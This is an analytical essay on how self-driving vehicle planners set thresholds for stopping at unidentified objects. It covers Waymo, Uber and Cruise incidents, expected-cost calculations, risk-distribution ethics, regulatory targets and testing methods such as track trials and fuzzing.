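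A car can also be right to rank one hazard above another. heise online's *Robotaxi in oncoming traffic* describes a video of a Waymo car driving in the oncoming lane in central San Francisco for 30 seconds. Waymo defended the manoeuvre, saying the car had recognized a risk that someone had fallen in its own lane and had carefully moved into a free oncoming lane to pass. Giving a possible fallen person that much room is reasonable if the other lane is empty. But even at 15 mph a car covers about 200 metres in 30 seconds, much more than it needs to pass one person, and the longer it stays in that lane, the more likely it is to meet oncoming traffic.

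The last two rows of the table belong to recall 26E-086, one of two that Waymo filed on 19 November 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each appears to cover the whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The three incidents on 9 November happened after Waymo released an update on 6 November to keep its cars away from closed lanes. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, and by the end of November it had no permanent remedy.

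*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes the published cause as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which points to a recognition problem. Wilkins credits the words to the California regulator but links them to the recall filing, so their origin is slightly uncertain. "Failing to avoid" could also describe a car that recognized the closure and entered it anyway. Still, these incidents happened after Waymo changed the ranking in June, which suggests that the ranking was never the only problem.

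A related incident looks more like a case of progress outweighing a hazard. The day after the three cars entered the construction zone, a Waymo tried to overtake police officers who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. It drove briefly onto the shoulder before the officers blocked the car. The software may have recognized the roadblock and tried to pass anyway, or it may have treated the police cars as ordinary slow traffic. Rivers does not report which, and only the first would make this such a case.

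### An officer out of sight and a person under the car

The other November recall, 26E-087, concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* summarizes Waymo's account of a crash on 8 May 2026. An officer at an intersection signalled a Waymo to stop, and it stopped at the line. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the intersection seemed clear, the car drove in and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstacle.

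According to TecnoAndroid, the car drove on because its software kept no memory of the police officer's signal once the officer was out of view. If that is right, the car did not put getting moving ahead of the signal, though it would have looked that way to anyone watching, and changing the order of the planner's goals would not have helped. The software needed to keep the signal in memory until an officer cancelled it, much as Uber's software in Tempe needed to keep the pedestrian's tracking history when her label changed.

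Waymo began sending out an update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. TecnoAndroid attributes the long gap between the crash and the recall partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how a car should handle hand signals.

In the worst known case of this type, on 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise later published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The accompanying technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and the car was designed to pull over after a side impact.

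The Cruise crash was mainly a failure of perception. The car moved in order to clear the lane, but its software had not detected that a person was under the car, so it never weighed her safety against the traffic behind. The school bus cases differ because the Waymo cars were already yielding to the bus when the other rule took precedence.

The Cruise collision shows that pulling over needs its own risk threshold. Developers often treat pulling over as the safe response when something has gone wrong, and after a minor side impact it usually is. But after hitting a person, a car should stay where it is if there is even a very small chance that the person is still beneath it. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to make them stay still after this kind of collision.

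### Pressure on the people who set the threshold

Commercial goals can also affect a vehicle without appearing in its planner, by influencing the engineers who choose its settings or the managers who decide where it drives. After the Tempe crash, press reports claimed that this had happened at Uber.

Streetsblog California's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* cites two of these reports. Amir Efrati of The Information cited two unnamed sources at Uber who said the company had "tuned" its emergency braking to be less sensitive to unidentified objects. Timothy Lee of Ars Technica reported that Uber was rushing to meet an internal goal of carrying paying passengers in Arizona by the end of 2018, and noted that unnecessary braking makes the ride less comfortable.

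The claim about tuning is plausible. The NTSB later documented the one-second pause and the software's treatment of objects labelled "other". These fit what the unnamed sources described, but they don't prove that Uber deliberately made its braking less sensitive to unidentified objects.

The link to the launch goal is weaker. Streetsblog California implies a connection by mentioning the tuning and the deadline together, but it gives no evidence that one led to the other. Uber could have wanted fewer false alarms even without a launch date. The article also dates from the NTSB's preliminary report, when the public had only the operator's word that no device had distracted her. The final investigation contradicted her, so other early accounts deserve some caution.

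If a launch goal did affect the braking, it could have done so through the penalty the planner applies to a needless stop. An engineer who expects a jerky ride to put off customers will set that penalty higher, which raises the hazard threshold even though the planner has no information about a launch.

After at least one further violation in early December 2025, the school district in Austin asked Waymo to limit its service when children travel to and from school. The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, told CNN that Waymo "did not agree with our risk assessment" and declined the request, according to Wilkins. This account is direct evidence that Waymo kept its cars running despite a known hazard, but it comes from the other party to the dispute, and Waymo did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

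Waymo's decision would be easier to defend if its cars were safer than the human drivers who would have replaced them. The company reports 92% fewer crashes with pedestrian injuries in the cities where it operates, and NPR notes that two independent analyses support its claim to be safer than human drivers. But an average over all driving doesn't show whether the cars are safer near a school bus, where they had a known fault. Limiting the service for a few hours on school days would have avoided those encounters and cost Waymo some fares.

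Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, argues in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* that Waymo kept operating after quick fixes for floods, school buses and construction zones, and that further incidents followed each time. He thinks a company that put safety first would have started a full investigation after the first Phoenix incident on 11 April, without waiting for the five that followed.

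His criticism of the fixes is largely fair, and the closed-lane incidents in October and November strengthen it. But Waymo did restrict freeway driving after the Phoenix incidents and again after the Bay Area ones, at some cost to its business. It resumed too early at least once, which could reflect commercial pressure or overconfidence in the fix. The recall filings don't show which.

Wilkins also reports that Waymo began reprogramming its cars to drive more aggressively around the time of the Austin dispute. That would be a change in priorities across all of its driving, but he does not connect it to the school bus incidents, which Waymo blames on a change in prediction.

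Tesla lets the driver make a similar choice. In October 2025 it introduced a "Mad Max" profile for its driver-supervised Full Self-Driving software, with higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than its existing "Hurry" profile. NHTSA said it was in contact with Tesla to gather more information and that the human driver remained fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. A higher speed leaves less time to respond to an unidentified object, as with the van at 55 mph, but NHTSA's interest is not evidence that the profile makes the software less likely to brake for one.

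None of these cases involves a delivery deadline. The closest is Uber's launch goal, which would have influenced engineers over months, whereas the van's late fee affects a single decision on the road. The school bus cases are better evidence that a lower-ranked goal can override a higher-ranked one in real software, but the lower-ranked goal there was to let other vehicles pass.

If a planner's penalty for lateness did cause a real van to hit something, the public might never find out. The manufacturer could truthfully report that its software had detected a tyre and failed to respond appropriately. Waymo's explanation of its collisions with chains and gates was hardly more specific. To find the cause, an investigator would need to know the total penalty the planner gave each option just before the crash, and how much of it came from lateness.

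## Checking the rule against hypothetical cases

A developer can check a planner's penalties with invented cases, without waiting for a crash as an investigator must. The developer works out what the van would do in one situation, changes a single feature, and works it out again. The developer should be able to give a good reason for any change in the van's response. If the response stays the same after an important change, the rule has left something out.

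*Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) describes how philosophers use hypothetical cases by comparing two similar ones that people judge differently, then looking for the difference that explains why. In an example from *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016), a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A car that minimized total harm would always hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive. Many people would find this unfair to the rider who took more care.

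The van stops when the probability p that the object is dangerous exceeds C / (C + H), where C is the $2 cost of a needless stop and H is the $200,000 of harm that stopping for a dangerous object avoids on average.

### A closed cardboard box

Suppose the dark shape 90 metres ahead is a closed cardboard box, large enough for a small child to hide in. Almost every such box is empty, and hitting an empty one does little damage. p is now the chance that the box holds a child, and H is the value of preventing one death. Economists call this the value of a statistical life because they derive it from what people will pay to reduce small risks. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently puts it at $14.2 million, above the $10 million in the earlier examples. The van's threshold for the box is then about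 1 in 7 million.

If the box is flat, a child cannot fit inside, and the van can carry on. If wind slides the box along the road, the box is probably empty, so p falls. If the box moves without wind, p rises sharply. These are good reasons for the van to respond differently, but a rule that sorted objects only by height would miss the last two.

Finding p is harder. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need records of about 21 million closed boxes, all empty, to show that p was below the threshold. Nobody is likely to have these records, so the developer has to guess. The table includes the option of slowing down, which again costs $0.20 and avoids 60% of the harm.

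| Guessed chance that the box holds a child | Expected harm of carrying on | Cheapest response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $14.20 | Stop |
| 1 in 10 million | $1.42 | Slow down |
| 1 in 100 million | $0.14 | Carry on |

If the developer can't choose between these guesses, stopping risks the smallest loss. At worst, it costs $1.86 more than the best response, compared with $3.88 for slowing and $12.20 for carrying on. This holds only if a stop costs $2, which it would not in heavy traffic.

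Replacing the child with an adult tests whether age should matter. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission used to value a child's life at twice an adult's, but withdrew this guidance in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The Federal Register notice (2026) cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who saw "no sound rationale" for the approach. Geisslinger and colleagues also deliberately leave age out of their harm model. Doubling the value of a child's life would halve the threshold, which matters much less than a hundredfold uncertainty in p.

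### A pile of leaves

Children sometimes hide in piles of leaves. Suppose a child is hiding in 1 of every 100,000 piles on a road beside a school, but in only 1 of every 100 million on a freeway. Driving through a pile at 50 mph would have an expected harm of $142 beside the school and $0.14 on the freeway. The van should stop for the pile beside the school and drive through the one on the freeway, even if they look identical.

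The difference comes from the base rate, which is how often such piles hide a child. Suppose the sensors detect a bulge that is ten times as common in piles that hide a child as in piles that don't. The chance of a child rises to about 1 in 10,000 beside the school, which justifies a stop, and to about 1 in 10 million on the freeway, which justifies only a slowdown.

However, this comparison changes more than one feature. Roads beside schools usually have lower speed limits and lighter traffic than freeways, which affects both C and H. A cleaner test keeps the pile beside the school and changes only the time, from 3 p.m. to 3 a.m. If the van responds the same way at both times, its rule probably ignores base rates.

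Location can also change the answer for a bad reason. Himmelreich points out that US courts base damages partly on the victim's lost income, which gives manufacturers an incentive to make cars drive more carefully in rich areas. If a developer set H at the expected payout, and this was $12 million in one neighbourhood and $3 million in another, the threshold would be four times as high in the poorer one. Copying human drivers would not solve this, because studies he cites found that drivers discriminate by age, race and income when deciding whether to yield to pedestrians. The developer should use location to estimate the chance that someone is there, but value that person's life the same everywhere.

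### A car close behind

In the next case, the object is the original dark shape again, but the van has already spent one second trying to identify it. The van now has to brake at 4.4 metres per second squared to stop in time, and the driver behind needs a gap of about 14 metres to avoid hitting the van. If the gap is 30 metres, a needless stop still costs about $2. If the gap is 10 metres and the driver reacts as assumed, the driver will hit the van.

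If the crash would cost $15,000, C rises to $15,002 and the threshold rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 7%. If the follower is a motorcyclist and the crash would cost $100,000, the threshold is about 33%. The van should take the follower into account, but under these thresholds it could drive at full speed over something that could well be dangerous. This suggests that the developer has left out a better option.

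The van can brake more gently. At 3.2 metres per second squared, the driver behind needs only about 7 metres, and the van reaches the shape at about 26 mph with little more than a quarter of its original kinetic energy. If it had braked at this rate immediately, it would have stopped without a crash. A high threshold at this point is partly a result of the van's delay in braking.

In another variation, the van considers who is to blame for the small gap. Geisslinger and colleagues treat the rear driver as responsible for a rear-end collision, as insurers often do, and their planner gives less weight to a road user's risk when that road user is responsible for it. If the van halved the weight of the follower's risk, its threshold would fall from 7% to about 3.6%. This seems fair to a driver who chose to tailgate, but less fair to a child in that driver's back seat. Reducing the weight would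 also let a developer discount a danger that the van had helped to create by braking late.

### Sharing risk among road users

Geisslinger and colleagues combine this responsibility principle with three others. Their planner first applies the maximum acceptable risk, then ranks the remaining paths partly by

risk cost = w₁B + w₁R′ + w₂E + w₃M,

where the w's are weights. B is the average risk across all road users, and R′ is a negative term that reduces the cost for those responsible for the danger. E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users, so a lower value means a more equal distribution. M is the worst harm that could happen to anyone, whatever its probability, raised to a power of at least 1.

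Suppose the van has three plans, and the only people at risk are a person who may be in the road and the driver behind. Harm again runs from 0 to 1.

| Plan | Risk to person ahead (per 100,000) | Risk to driver behind (per 100,000) | Average (B) | Difference (E) | Worst possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Brake gently | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Brake hard | 0 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 0.3 |

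Braking hard has the lowest average risk and the mildest worst case, but braking gently spreads the risk most equally. The equality principle therefore favours braking gently, even though the total risk is higher. Under that principle alone, a risk of 50 for both people would even rank better than a risk of 8 for one of them, so it needs to be combined with the average risk.

A planner that used the worst-harm principle alone would fail the cardboard box test, since the van would stop for every closed box. Raising the harm to a power, which is meant to make up for ignoring probability, does not help much because a power of 8 shrinks a harm of 0.3 to less than 0.0001 but leaves a harm of 1 unchanged. Unless the developer rescales the terms, the worst-harm term can easily outweigh average risks of a few in 100,000.

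Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimized only the automated vehicle's own risk, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They gave the principles equal weight but did not test responsibility, because the simulated road users could not react to the vehicle. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, their planner left the vehicle's own risk about the same and clearly reduced the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. But in the simulated crashes, harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under both planners. That similarity may be due to chance, since there were few crashes. Still, the lower calculated risks are weaker evidence, because the planner was designed to minimize them.

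*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* raises the further objection that Geisslinger and colleagues estimate every risk from the automated vehicle's point of view. The driver behind the van may not know that it is about to brake, so the danger is greater from his point of view. The paper's planner also estimates how uncertain other road users are about the vehicle's next move. In 683 simulated scenarios, a planner that balanced both viewpoints exposed the vehicle to 7.5% to 8.7% more risk than a selfish one did, and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%.

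A planner that considered only other people's viewpoints had the worst overall result because it put its own vehicle at much greater risk. The researchers chose the other drivers' levels of uncertainty by hand, and those drivers did not react to the vehicle, so the percentages may not hold in real traffic.

Goodall (2014), in *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, asks whether an automated vehicle should expose its passengers to a small risk to spare others an equal or greater one. This question doesn't arise for the delivery van, which has no passengers. The van can accept damage to itself and its parcels to protect either person.

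### A van carrying urgent medicine

Under strict priority, the commercial late fee did not count in the decision to stop. But if the parcel is medicine, a delay can also harm a person. Suppose stopping for the shape delays the medicine enough to raise a patient's risk of death by one in a million. At $14.2 million per death, this raises the cost of stopping by $14.20, from $2 to $16.20. The threshold increases by a factor of about 8.1, to 8.1 in 100,000.

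The same $14.2 million should apply to a person lying in the road. If 1 dangerous object in 50 is a person, H rises to $284,000. This lowers both thresholds by about 30%, but the threshold for medicine is still about 8.1 times the ordinary one.

If the van is 20 minutes early and the patient doesn't need the medicine until the scheduled time, the stop adds no medical risk and its cost returns to $2. If the parcel contains shoes and the company would lose $14.20 for lateness, the cost should still be $2 for this decision. A weighted sum that treated that loss and the patient's risk alike would fail this check. The company has a reason to label too many parcels urgent, so someone who doesn't profit from faster deliveries should estimate the medical risk.

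Slowing down helps here as well. Suppose it causes a tenth of the delay that stopping does, so that it costs $1.62 if the shape is harmless. For a shape with a 5 in 100,000 chance of being dangerous, the expected cost is $10 for carrying on, about $16 for stopping, and about $5.60 for slowing, including the remaining risk.

It is less clear whether the patient's risk should count as much as the risk to a person in the road. If the van hits someone, it kills them, whereas if the medicine is late, the illness kills the patient. Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends this distinction with a case in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. An automated vehicle could save the crowd by accelerating into the motorcyclist and killing him. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the vehicle to brake instead, even though more people will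 die. If killing counted twice as much as letting someone die, H would double from $200,000, and the medicine threshold would fall to about 4 in 100,000.

### The dispute over invented cases

Much of the debate about hypothetical cases concerns trolley problems, named after a thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In a common version for cars, a vehicle must either hit a child or swerve into a tunnel wall and kill its passenger.

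Goodall lists four common criticisms of these dilemmas: they offer only two options, fix the outcomes in advance, assume perfect knowledge, and seem unrealistic. The van cases avoid some of these problems because the van can slow down and the object is unidentified. But they still assume that the developer knows p, which can be a weak assumption, as the cardboard box shows.

Himmelreich adds that a car may rarely face a real dilemma, because by the time a collision is unavoidable, it may have too little control left to choose who is harmed. The van roughly fits this description, since it can still make a hard stop for the first 1.7 seconds, but after that its options shrink quickly. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, goes further, arguing that in such a dilemma, braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving. If she is right, the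 car hardly ever has to choose whom to harm, although her argument does not cover a van that has 90 metres ahead of it and a clear lane beside it.

Goodall and Himmelreich would rather study everyday risk. Goodall proposes an expected-cost calculation like the van's and illustrates it with a Google patent. In the example, a car stuck behind a truck could move left for a better view of the traffic light. The patent gives hitting a pedestrian a harm score of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001%, for a penalty of 1. Being hit from behind has a penalty of 3, and all the crash risks together total 6.5. If the car is going to turn right, however, moving left adds a penalty of 50 for interfering with the turn.

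The numbers are only examples, and here the crash risks and the planned turn both count against moving left. But if the car had to take a risk to make its turn, the same weights would lead it to accept almost eight times the crash risk in the patent's example, so an everyday case can reveal a bad weight as well as a dilemma can.

Himmelreich argues that everyday driving matters because software applies each choice across a whole fleet. If 10,000 vans each encounter ten unidentified objects a day, the fleet has 36.5 million of these encounters a year. Accepting an extra 1 in 10 million chance of death each time would add between three and four expected deaths a year. He also thinks engineers must specify what human drivers do by feel, such as how much to slow down when another car is close behind.

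In reply, Keeling compares trolley problems with the physics of an ideal gas. No real gas is ideal, but the ideal gas law still helps predict how real gases behave. He argues that a planner cannot maximize expected value until someone has decided what is valuable, and that invented cases help with that decision even if they never happen. He concedes that the cases are poor instructions for a vehicle, which will rarely have information on how many people a collision would involve or their chances of survival.

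This is a good defence of the medicine case, because no amount of driving data could settle whether the patient's risk should count. It is a weak defence of the box case, where the developer doesn't know how many boxes have children in them.

They also disagree about who should decide. Himmelreich says people disagree too deeply about dilemmas for a moral theory to settle them, so society needs a political compromise. Keeling agrees that the public must broadly accept the answer, but says acceptance is not enough because a majority could choose an unjust rule. Goodall makes a related point about consent. In another patent, a car moves away from a large truck and closer to a small car, which may reduce total harm but shifts risk onto the small car's occupants without asking them.

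### What people say they would accept

Surveys could show which trade-offs the public accepts, but most ask about dilemmas. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports four experiments in which most participants would program a car to save five pedestrians over its driver, though the choice depended on the perceived risk of injury. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* (Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding time pressure and a third option changed the results. Developers should therefore be careful about copying answers to a forced choice into a planner that can also slow the car.

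In *All things equal*, Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts who develop or regulate automated vehicles or work in related fields. They gave the experts two fatal dilemmas, then changed details such as the number of people or who was on the wrong side of the road. Eight experts changed their answers in both cases, eight in one, and 13 in neither. Another 11 wavered without committing to a new answer, and six avoided the question. Seventeen referred to the number of lives at stake and ten to the rules of the road. One of the six who avoided the question wanted the car to distribute risk according to several principles, much as Geisslinger and colleagues propose.

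Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, tested a situation closer to everyday driving. They asked a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany to position a self-driving car between two other road users. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved, and it was least likely if the car stayed in the middle. On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, even when they imagined themselves as passengers and the move raised their own risk.

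That result is more encouraging than earlier findings that people want other people's cars to protect everyone but prefer their own to protect its passengers. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a study by Joo and Kim that also found a mismatch between individual and social preferences. Krügel and Uhl ran a follow-up to check that people understood the task, and 99 of 108 participants correctly said the middle position was safest for them. But participants gave up nothing by moving a car on a screen, and people may be less generous when they buy one.

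None of these surveys asked how likely it must be that a dark shape is a person before a van should stop. In a survey cited in *Derivation of harmonised high-level safety requirements for self-driving cars using railway experience*, respondents expected driverless cars to be four to five times safer than human-driven ones, but that figure covers driving as a whole. A fleet could meet that target by avoiding ordinary collisions between cars and still use a threshold for stopping that is much too high for a person lying in the road.

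## Testing the threshold and correcting it on the road

Hypothetical cases can show that a rule is inconsistent, but not how many people the van would hit. A developer needs a target for that number and a test that the van could fail, but the law gives little guidance on what the target should be.

### What regulators ask for

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) describes the agency's mandate as protecting the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents caused by a vehicle's design, construction or performance, but attaches no number to that phrase. Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, explained in comments to the agency that US manufacturers certify their own vehicles and that NHTSA mostly decides what is unreasonable later, when it investigates a possible defect. Zoox and NHTSA therefore had no agreed limit to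 settle their dispute over false braking.

The engineering body SAE has proposed that a performance problem should count as an unreasonable risk only after an analysis of its frequency and severity, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). The planner already combines these two quantities when it calculates expected harm, but someone still has to decide how much expected harm is unreasonable.

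The draft of the new UN rules that Consumer Reports reviewed requires an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The system must also detect and respond to relevant objects and avoid unreasonable disruption to traffic, so the draft covers both driving over a person and stopping for a shadow.

Consumer Reports objects that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria. A proposed guidance text, summarized by GlobalAutoRegs, would let manufacturers combine several approaches to the comparison, with none presumed better than the others, and have them explain how they apply it. Japan's representative told the UN forum that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence,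 that the remaining risk is acceptable. A developer could therefore choose the hazard threshold, the target and the method of comparison, and then defend all three in the same safety case.

The forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation on vehicle approvals cannot take effect before the end of January 2027, because the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. It will then take effect unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force about a month after adoption. A companion global regulation becomes US law only if the US government adopts it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country is expected to begin the adoption process,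 but may instead give written reasons for not incorporating the rule.

The European Union already requires documentation showing that a fully automated vehicle poses no unreasonable safety risks to its occupants or other road users throughout the system's lifetime. The EU regulation, as adopted in 2022, also includes a non-binding figure of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 30 mph, that is one death per 300 million miles, or about 0.33 per 100 million. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems on 30 July 2026, and it will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027.

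Two voluntary standards describe how to build the safety argument, but neither supplies a numerical threshold. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a camera mistaking a shadow for an object. Under this standard, the developer chooses an acceptance criterion and derives a validation target from it, for example a number of hours without dangerous behaviour. UL 4600 sets out what a safety case for an autonomous product should cover, including indicators that the developer can keep measuring after release.

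### From a national death rate to one dark shape

The US death rate is a reasonable place to start. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) puts it at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024. Suppose a developer aims to match this rate, assigns 1% of it to unidentified objects, and expects one such object every 1,000 miles. The allowance per encounter is

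1.10 / 100,000,000 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 1.1 deaths per 10 million encounters.

The developer can use the 3/n rule to estimate how far the fleet must drive to show, by driving alone, that the van meets this allowance. The allowance is 1.1 deaths per 10 billion miles, so the fleet would have to drive about 27 billion miles without a death from an unidentified object. (The older rate of about 1.2 would give an allowance of 1.2 deaths per 10 billion miles and a distance of 25 billion miles.) Driving 27 billion miles would take about 260 years at 2 million miles a week, the distance Waymo's fleet was covering when NHTSA looked into its school bus violations. One such death along the way would raise the requirement to about 43 billion miles.

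Using either of two recent national death rates changes the mileage by 11% or less. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) gives 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, and the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* gives 1.12 for the first half, by its own count. A competent and careful driver presumably does better than the national average, which includes drunk and distracted drivers. If the careful driver's rate is half the average, the mileage doubles.

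The 1% share is much less certain. The AAA Foundation's estimate of 72 debris deaths a year is about 0.2% of all US road deaths, so a 1% share would allow the van about five times drivers' current rate of debris deaths. However, that estimate excludes live animals and people lying in the road, and nobody has published a share that includes them. With a share of 0.2%, the developer would need about 140 billion miles.

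The number of encounters depends on what the software logs. If it recorded an unidentified object every 10 miles instead of every 1,000, the allowance would fall to 1.1 deaths per billion encounters, but the mileage would stay the same. Before comparing two systems' allowances, a developer has to check that both systems count encounters the same way.

Under its original threshold, the van could drive on if the chance that a shape was dangerous was at most 1 in 100,000. If 1 dangerous object in 50 is a person, and hitting that person is fatal, driving on at exactly the threshold carries a 2 in 10 million chance of a death, nearly twice the allowance. But the allowance is an average over all encounters, and most shapes are much less likely to be dangerous, so the threshold could still be acceptable. The developer would need the whole distribution of estimated probabilities to find out.

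The allowance also has to cover mistakes outside the planner, including objects that the detector never reports and false braking. Suppose one needless hard stop in a million kills somebody in a following vehicle. If the van stops hard for nothing in 1 encounter out of 20, false braking alone causes 0.5 deaths per 10 million encounters, almost half of the total.

A developer can get evidence sooner by counting crashes instead of deaths. The AAA Foundation's figures imply about one police-reported debris crash per 60 million miles, so about 190 million miles without one would suggest the fleet does better than the average driver. At 2 million miles a week, that takes less than two years. The comparison is rough, because a city robotaxi may meet less debris than a car on a freeway, and a low rate of minor crashes does not guarantee a low rate of deaths.

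### Staging the rare case

Over those 27 billion miles, the fleet would encounter about 27 million unidentified objects. If one in a million of them is a person lying in the road, the fleet would encounter only about 27 such people. A test team can stage that many encounters on a track, using a dummy, in a few days.

The developer now has to estimate the failure rate for the dangerous case alone. That rate can be at most 1.1 per 10 million encounters, the same as the allowance for deaths, assuming that every failure is fatal and nothing else counts against the allowance.

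| Share of unidentified objects that are people | Highest permitted failure rate | Consecutive successes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 11% | 27 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.1% | 270 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.11% | 2,700 |

Even 2,700 trials are feasible. The first column is the weak point, because the developer has to know how often people lie in the road, and track tests can't measure that. The trials also have to vary. Laying the same dummy on the same dry tarmac 27 times is closer to repeating one test than to running 27 different ones, and the van may still fail when the dummy wears dark clothes on a wet night.

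In a useful set of trials, the van would drive at 50 mph towards a tyre, a flattened box, a dummy lying down and a real shadow, in an order unknown to the engineers who tuned the software. The team would record the distance at which the van first detected each object, when it began to brake, how hard it braked and its speed when it reached the object. The shadow matters as much as the dummy, because without it a van that stopped for everything would get a perfect score.

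In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 US adults, 79% supported a "vision test" to check that automated vehicles detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver would.

In July 2025, the Chinese car website Dongchedi published a large comparison of this kind, covering 36 models with driver assistance in six hazard scenarios on a closed highway. Two Teslas did best, passing five of the six. These were Level 2 systems, so the results are weak evidence about driverless vehicles. Small tests like this are also limited because, if a car gets a single run at a scenario, a pass rules out only failure rates above 95%.

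### Tests for braking at nothing

Regulators set pass marks for false braking, although these are for emergency braking systems that assist a driver. The 2024 US rule for light vehicles, FMVSS 127, has two such tests, both at 80 km/h (about 50 mph). In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover trenches during roadworks. In the other, it drives between two parked cars. The system fails if its automatic braking adds a peak deceleration of 0.25 g or more (about 2.5 m/s²). The UN rule for heavy vehicles has also included a run between two parked cars, at about 31 mph.

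The limit of 0.25 g, about 2.5 metres per second squared, suits the van, which could brake at 2 metres per second squared while its sensors collected more data on the plate, and still pass. But a steel plate mainly tests radar, because it returns a strong echo. Shadows mainly test cameras, so a system could pass both US tests and still brake for every shadow on a sunny road.

Another weakness of fixed tests is that developers know them in advance. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), by a team led by Ziwen Wan at the University of California, Irvine, presents PlanFuzz, a tool that searches for unknown failures instead. It automatically looks for harmless arrangements of objects that make a planner too cautious. PlanFuzz generates many variations of a scene and measures how close the planner comes to an unjustified stop or other failure, then steers the search towards the scenes most likely to cause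 a failure.

The researchers applied it to three planners from Autoware and Apollo, another open-source driving system, and found nine previously unknown faults. In some cases, cardboard boxes or bicycles at the side of the road made the vehicle stop permanently on an empty street or at an empty intersection, according to UC Irvine (2022). In another test, the vehicle failed to make a planned lane change because of a nonexistent threat. The team followed up with simulations and recordings from real vehicles, and set up a course on the University of California, Los Angeles, campus.

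These faults were in the planning software. The boxes were real and off the road, so a better detector would still have reported them and the vehicle would still have stopped. A developer who treats all false braking as a perception problem would miss such faults.

However, the nine faults don't show how often such arrangements occur by chance, because the researchers were looking for the worst arrangements of ordinary objects that an attacker could use to stop a vehicle. Research planners from 2022 may also be more cautious than the software in a commercial fleet. The method is still useful for the van, because each fault it finds becomes a permanent test for later versions of the software.

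For safety, it would be more important to search for the opposite mistake, failing to brake for a dangerous object. The same kind of tool could vary the object's size, darkness and position until the van made that mistake. *Too Afraid to Drive* looked only for excessive caution, so its results are no evidence that a vehicle will brake when it should.

### Replay and simulation

Replay feeds recorded sensor data into new software and compares its decisions with those of the old software. It is cheap and uses recordings of real shadows and tyres. It works best until the new software would act differently, because after that the recording no longer matches what the sensors would have measured. If the new software would have braked at 80 metres, the recording still shows the object approaching at 50 mph.

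Simulation avoids this problem by generating the rest of the scene, but the result depends on the model. The UN rules require test environments, including virtual ones, to meet credibility criteria. According to Sidley, the draft would also let authorities ask for demonstrations, audits or extra tests to check a manufacturer's claims.

*Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations* (Gong and Wang, 2026), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, models the braking of a Volvo city bus and compares the model with track recordings. The tests covered a stationary car, crossing cyclists, and adult and child pedestrians, some of them at night. In one scenario, a pedestrian started to cross and then turned back, which tested for false braking.

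Of 13 braking events, seven were clean enough for calibration. The real brakes typically responded about 0.3 seconds after the command and reached 78% of the commanded peak, but individual events ranged from 59% to 129%.

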